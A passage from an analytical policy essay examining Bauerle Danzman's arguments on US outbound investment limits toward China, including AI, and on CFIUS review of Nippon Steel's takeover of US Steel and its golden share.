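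That is hard to reconcile with a condition Bauerle Danzman gave the House in July 2025. She said the government should limit outbound investment only in technologies "for which the US holds a lead", because broader limits would harm innovation too much. The reasoning seems to be that where China is level or ahead, American investors have less to teach and may have something to learn. American companies still have the strongest AI models, but Chinese companies are close behind, and she doesn't say how large a lead has to be. Her condition probably supports limits on investment in the most advanced models for now, but it gives little support to a ban on investment in all AI, which includes many ordinary products where an American lead is small or doubtful.

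A complete ban does have advantages. Investors wouldn't have to find out how much computing power a Chinese company had used, and Treasury wouldn't have to update the thresholds as developers learned to train better models with less. Bauerle Danzman wants rules to be both clear and narrow, which is difficult to achieve for AI.

### Doubts about acting alone

Bauerle Danzman has never claimed that investment controls could stop China's progress, and *Sand in the Silicon* says they can "only slow" it. In December 2022, two months after the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips, she and Kilcrease published "The Illusion of Controls" in *Foreign Affairs*. Its subtitle predicted that unilateral attempts to contain China's technological ambitions "will fail".

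In *A tool is not a strategy* (2025), she compares technology with the dollar. Banks almost everywhere need dollars, which makes US financial sanctions hard to escape. The US hold on key technologies is less secure, and export controls are harder to enforce. The United States can extend its rules to foreign products that rely on American technology, but this angers allies. US enforcement has also often been weaker than the rhetoric. Officials put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, then approved licenses for $87 billion in sales to the company by the end of 2020.

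She also fears that controls will teach China to do without American technology. In her Senate testimony, she gave the example of Russia, which struggled to get advanced chips after it invaded Ukraine. That pressure would stop working if Chinese companies could make those chips without help from the United States or its allies.

Supporters of chip controls interpret the same case differently. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the controls had substantially degraded Russia's military capabilities, and argued that the United States should keep as large a technological lead as possible. Supporters can also point out that China was pursuing self-sufficiency years before the chip controls and might have built its own industry without them. The controls also became less unilateral once the Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the essential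 equipment, adopted their own. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

Liang's remark supports both chip controls and Bauerle Danzman's view that cutting off plain money achieves little. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much a delay matters. Controls that eventually fail might still be worthwhile if a few years' lead in AI could decide a military contest, but driving China to build its own supply chain could be a serious mistake if the competition lasts for decades.

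Some of her own evidence weakens her argument that other investors would replace Americans. In her 2024 data, the United States is by far the largest foreign investor in the sensitive Chinese sectors. Officials abroad also told her and her co-authors that their economies had less need for such rules because they had no large venture capital industry. This suggests that American venture funds, and particularly their expertise, would be hard to replace quickly. Corporate investment from other countries is a bigger worry, and the 2024 comments urged the US government to discuss it with allies instead of concentrating on venture capital.

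The November 2025 report of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) task force on which she served was similarly cautious. According to Indiana University, it recommends that the government intervene only where a clear market failure endangers national security, and sets out strategies for keeping the US lead in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. The report represents a bipartisan group, so Bauerle Danzman may not agree with every detail of its recommendations. The policy page of her website lists a briefing on the report that she gave to lieutenant governors for CFR, but no separate statement of her views.

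### What the government adopted

In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which puts the Treasury program into statute and widens it. The table compares her main recommendations from May 2024 with the results so far.

| Her recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Use bans and reporting, not case-by-case screening | The Treasury program works this way, and the COINS Act keeps the system. |
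| Rely on narrow sectors, with lists as a supplement | The program covers three sectors. The COINS Act names five, and Treasury has proposed a sixth. |
| Put the CMIC list into law and extend it to private companies and more sectors | The program doesn't do this. Treasury's 2026 proposal uses a separate Pentagon list to turn some reportable investments into banned ones. |
| Leave out supply chains and local jobs | The program has no such tests. Congress gave military modernization, surveillance and human rights as the reasons for the COINS Act. |
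| Add an intangible benefits test | Treasury covers most purchases of private shares, whatever help the investor gives. |
| Limit the expansion of existing businesses and moves into restricted work | The program exempts money that maintains a subsidiary's earlier operations. It covers a change of business that the investor knows is coming, but generally not one that the investor couldn't foresee. |

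The match between the recommendations and the program is fairly close, but it doesn't show that she caused it. Three of the recommendations were to keep features already in the 2023 executive order behind the program. Bauerle Danzman herself explains that the Biden administration issued that order to head off broader legislation in Congress, and acted only after other G7 countries had accepted the general idea.

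The program has also begun to supply the information she wanted. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), the proposed rule that would carry out the COINS Act, reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly five a month. That fits her suspicion that the problem was modest, but the total leaves out investments that people abandoned because of the rules and any they failed to report.

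Treasury is nevertheless moving toward much broader limits. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule to Implement Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act* lists the act's five sectors as semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The sixth would be biotechnology, including work on vaccines, other medicines and biofuels. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, report that the restrictions would also extend to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exclude stock purchases. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told them that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can".

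Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the proposed bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. They are broader than anything Bauerle Danzman has recommended. Treasury is accepting public comments until December 7, 2026, and has until March 13, 2027 to issue the final rules.

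## The sale of US Steel and her case for narrow reviews

Bauerle Danzman also wants narrow rules for foreign companies that buy American ones. Between January 2024 and June 2025, she wrote five articles for the Atlantic Council about one such purchase, Nippon Steel's takeover of US Steel. She favored the sale throughout and criticized both President Biden, who blocked it, and President Trump, who approved it.

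### The bid and the block

In August 2023, US Steel turned down an offer of $35 a share from Cleveland-Cliffs, an Ohio steelmaker, and invited better ones. That December, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, offered $55 a share, about $14.1 billion in total. The United Steelworkers union immediately opposed the sale. US Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a swing state, and during the 2024 presidential campaign Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump all opposed the sale too.

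Bauerle Danzman (2024) argued in *The US Steel deal is a test of friendshoring*, published that January, that the sale tested the Biden administration's policy of moving supply chains to friendly countries. Nippon wanted to serve North American customers by making steel in the United States, where energy was cheap and tariffs kept out competitors, so she saw very little risk that it would move production abroad. The merged company would be the world's second-largest steelmaker and a counterweight to China, which has six of the ten largest. She asked what foreign buyer the United States would accept if it refused one from a G7 ally.

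She took one security worry seriously. Nippon's shares trade in Tokyo, so a Chinese company might someday buy Nippon and get US Steel with it. She considered this very unlikely because hostile takeovers of Japanese companies are notoriously difficult.

The companies filed with CFIUS in March 2024. By September, news outlets were reporting that Biden would block the sale, and Bauerle Danzman responded in an Atlantic Council piece, *Biden blocking Nippon Steel’s purchase of US Steel puts ‘friendshoring’ and more at risk*. She found it "perhaps understandable" that an administration in a close election would side with a powerful union. But she warned that a politicized CFIUS would be very hard to repair, and that Japan could use its own screening law against American investors.

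The CFIUS agencies couldn't agree on what to do. The State Department, where Bauerle Danzman had worked, was among the agencies that thought tougher conditions could handle the risks, according to The Nation (2025). The committee sent the case to Biden on December 23, and he prohibited the sale on January 3, 2025.

She published *Biden's blocked US Steel deal carries big risks* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) the same day. Biden's decision was the first time a president had used CFIUS to stop a deal with no Chinese ownership or influence, and she thought he had stretched the meaning of national security to do it. In his 2022 order on CFIUS reviews, Biden had told the committee to consider critical supply chains, but the list the order relied on didn't include steel. He had also told it to consider whether allies could supply the product.

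She was also troubled that Biden had opposed the sale before CFIUS finished its analysis, while Cleveland-Cliffs was reportedly lobbying against its rival's bid. A future president, she wrote, might block deals by companies that hadn't praised him enough or donated to his campaign. She doubted that the United States could counter China in steel without allies, since Chinese companies make almost 60 percent of the world's steel and American ones less than 6 percent.

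### Trump's approval and the golden share

The companies sued, arguing that Biden's decision was political and violated their constitutional rights. In April 2025, Trump told CFIUS to start a new review of the sale. His June 13 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Federal Register, 2025), repeats Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security, but adds that a mitigation agreement could address the threat. The companies closed the deal five days later.

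The agreement gave the government a golden share, a special share that carries power over certain company decisions. The full text is secret, but Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025), a memo from Benjamin Joseloff's law firm, pieces together the main terms from press reports and statements by the companies and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Without the consent of the president or someone the president names, US Steel cannot:

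- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, reincorporate abroad or change its name;
- reduce or delay $14 billion in planned investment;
- move production or jobs out of the country;
- close or idle plants before certain dates, except for routine stoppages.

Other protections cover pay, foreign raw materials and acquisitions. The government can also appoint one of the company's three independent directors and must approve the other two. The share pays nothing, cannot be sold and never expires. The companies said they would invest about $11 billion by 2028. Lutnick's larger figure presumably includes spending after that date to finish a new plant.

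Bauerle Danzman first responded before most of these terms were public, in an Atlantic Council article of May 28, 2025. She wrote that most of the commitments resembled what Nippon had already offered Biden. Government power over the board was probably new, and she feared that officials would use it to manage the steel industry. She pointed out that Trump's own investment policy had promised to end open-ended mitigation agreements.

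By June 16, she knew more, and in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?* (Bauerle Danzman, 2025) she answered no, because the government took no stake away from the owners and wouldn't run the company from day to day. Yet she concluded that US Steel was "certainly now controlled by the US government". Britain has used golden shares to keep some influence over companies it privatized, such as the defense contractor BAE, but the US government had never owned US Steel.

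She expected the arrangement to cost the government little but everyone else a lot. Investors would pay less for a company whose owners can't decide on their own when to close a plant, and if golden shares became common, American companies would find it harder to raise money. She also doubted that the government could enforce all of its rights. If the economy weakened and Nippon stopped investing, officials would have few good ways to make it spend the money. She asked the government to explain when it would demand a golden share, and to demand one only in very rare cases.

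Trump first used the share that September to stop US Steel from shutting down its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which employed about 800 people (Fortune, 2025). As of April 2026, the company had complied. The government's power over closures was therefore more effective than her article might suggest, but her main example was forcing a company to invest billions of dollars, which is harder than forbidding a closure.

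### The argument for protecting domestic steel

The union saw Nippon as part of American steelmakers' problems. Its president, David McCall, welcomed Biden's block and called the company a "serial trade cheater", according to Hussein, Boak and Levy (2025). In a letter of January 2, 2025, quoted in Fastmarkets' *Biden blocks $15 billion US steel sale to Nippon Steel*, the union also said Nippon intended to reduce blast furnace capacity by shifting production from its members' mills to Big River, US Steel's newer mill in Arkansas. Blast furnaces make iron from ore, while Big River mostly melts scrap in electric furnaces. The shift would keep steelmaking in the United States, but with fewer union jobs and less capacity to make steel from ore.

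CFIUS made a broader argument in a December 2024 letter to the companies, which Cravath quotes. The committee said that because Nippon has mills in many countries, it might someday cut American production for reasons that would never arise for a purely American company. Biden went further and treated domestic ownership as a security priority in itself. Trump accepted foreign ownership, but his administration still demanded a veto over plant closures.

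Bauerle Danzman replies that CFIUS should deal with national security and leave wider economic interests alone. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to use a security review to protect a famous name or a union contract, but it is weaker on steel capacity, which can be both an economic and a military interest. A country that can't make enough steel during a long war has a security problem, and if foreign ownership makes plant closures more likely, the deal itself creates the kind of risk CFIUS exists to examine. According to Joseloff's firm, when the committee is worried about production capacity, it routinely makes companies consult the government before closing plants, so the idea wasn't new.

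Her factual arguments are stronger. American owners close mills too, and Nippon had more money and better technology to keep US Steel's mills running. In its letter, CFIUS said only that cuts were "possible". What happened at Granite City makes CFIUS's fear look more reasonable, since Nippon had owned the company for only about three months. But US Steel had said it needed Nippon's money to keep its plants open, so Granite City might well have closed under American ownership, with no golden share to prevent it. The capacity argument probably justifies a narrow agreement about closures and investment, but it doesn't justify Biden's block and is unrelated to several of Trump's conditions.

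An April 2026 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, defends the golden share and cites Bauerle Danzman's doubts about enforcement. It argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban, because the company can try to persuade the government each time. It also argues that the terms resemble those of past CFIUS agreements and that the government can get them only if the company consents.

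Nippon's consent was not entirely free, since Biden's prohibition would have stayed in force if the company had refused. Joseloff's firm also disagrees about the precedents. Past agreements often let the government reject a company's candidates for the board or veto a few decisions tied to a specific risk. It would be a significant departure for the government to appoint a director itself and veto such a wide range of decisions.

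The *Harvard Law Review* article is more convincing about the law. Congress barred courts from reviewing a president's finding that a deal threatens national security, so a legal challenge to the golden share would probably fail. Bauerle Danzman's call for restraint is therefore more important, because little else limits what a president can demand. Even the article says golden shares "may only rarely be the right solution".

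### Five principles for Congress

On July 16, 2025, four weeks after the sale closed, Bauerle Danzman told a House subcommittee that investment security policy should be clear, consistent, contained, collaborative and curious. She avoided judging specific deals at the hearing, but the US Steel sale is an obvious test of those principles.

She uses *clear* to mean that investors should understand their obligations and not face constantly changing rules. The US Steel case does poorly by this standard. Two presidents made the same finding about the same buyer within six months, but one prohibited the sale and the other allowed it. Neither explained the finding in his order, so the next Japanese or German buyer can't tell whether its industry will count as critical.

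*Consistent* means that companies get the same treatment whether or not they have friends in government. Biden listened to the union, and Trump reopened the case after Japan's prime minister and Republicans in Congress lobbied him. Nobody outside the two administrations can say how much this mattered, but a smaller foreign company would have struggled to get a second review.

Both parties at the hearing wanted politics out of CFIUS, and each blamed the other's president. According to the House Committee on Financial Services record, Joyce Beatty, a Democrat, said the US Steel and TikTok cases showed Trump was willing to disregard CFIUS's recommendations and use investments as leverage in trade talks. Andy Barr, a Republican, said Trump had followed the committee's advice and corrected Biden's mistake. CFIUS's second recommendation is confidential, so the public can't check either claim. Jonathan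 Samford, a lobbyist for foreign companies, said the deal had been "largely handled outside of the CFIUS process" because the Biden administration took a position before the formal review. Bauerle Danzman had already blamed both presidents in her May article.

When Beatty asked about the risks of Trump's approach, Bauerle Danzman answered that national security "is not a bargaining chip" and that elected officials should keep quiet about pending deals. Beatty then invited the other three witnesses to comment, but none did. Their silence is consistent with Bauerle Danzman's theory of business influence, which predicts caution from people whose members or clients need government approval, though they may have had nothing to add.

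The US Steel case fits worst with *contained*, the principle that governments should use these tools only for national security and in proportion to the risk. A veto over closing mills can pass that test, unlike one over the company's name, and it is hard to see why moving the head office to Cleveland would make the country less safe. At the hearing, Bauerle Danzman said she would be worried about conditions "quite far away from national security", especially if the company wasn't directly part of the defense supply chain. Samford and Brian Reissaus, the former CFIUS official, also wanted the committee to limit itself to security risks. Reissaus added that companies had withdrawn and refiled record numbers of cases from 2021 to 2023, even though Chinese investment had collapsed. He inferred that delays were increasingly affecting allies.

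*Collaborative* means working with allies, and Trump's decision was better than Biden's by this standard. Bauerle Danzman had predicted that allies would lose trust in the United States because of the block, but it lasted only five months, so her prediction is hard to test. Nippon pursued the deal for 18 months and accepted very unusual terms, but other companies may be less determined.

Finally, *curious* means checking regularly whether a policy works and dropping it if it doesn't. The golden share has no end date, and outsiders can't measure its costs and benefits properly while the agreement is secret. Congress could ask Treasury to report regularly how much steel capacity the vetoes have preserved and what they have cost the company.

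### From personal data to government stakes

Bauerle Danzman takes some new ideas of what counts as security seriously, as in her piece with Geoffrey Gertz on Grindr, which Brookings reprinted as *Is it a threat to US security that China owns Grindr* (2019). The app's Chinese owner had paid only about $245 million for it, but Grindr tracked its users' locations and held intimate information that a foreign government could use for blackmail. Those users included US officials and government contractors. She and Gertz thought the worry was "not as ludicrous as it seems", although CFIUS never gave its reasons.

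She could accept the Grindr case and reject the one against Nippon because the CFIUS test considers threat as well as vulnerability and consequence. The Chinese government had a plausible motive to exploit Grindr's data, and the harm could have been serious. In the US Steel case, the vulnerability was arguably real, but nobody showed that the Japanese steelmaker intended to harm the United States. CFIUS relied on Nippon's commercial incentives instead.

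TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, raised similar questions about data on a much larger scale. In September 2020, a month after leaving the State Department, Bauerle Danzman wrote a *Washington Post* article whose title asked why the government couldn't decide what to do about the app. Her CV also lists a 2022 Harvard Business School teaching case on TikTok and "data sovereignty", written with Jeremy Friedman and David Lane.

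By the time TikTok's restructuring was complete in January 2026, her worry had shifted to the new investors' close ties to the Trump administration. On January 23 she told ABC News that these ties raised the question of "whether we're trading one form of undue state influence for another".

The government has since gone well beyond golden shares. Hillman (2026), in *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, counts 37 deals involving direct government ownership between January 2025 and July 2026, worth $27.6 billion, including a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. Unlike the golden share, these are investments on which taxpayers can gain or lose money. Speaking to Bloomberg in January 2026, Bauerle Danzman said that picking winners distorts markets, and that leaving investment decisions to companies produces more innovation and wealth in the long run. But she didn't rule out government stakes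 for national security. She wanted Congress to help set the priorities and allocate the money, and asked how the government would keep "corruption and graft" out of the choice of companies.
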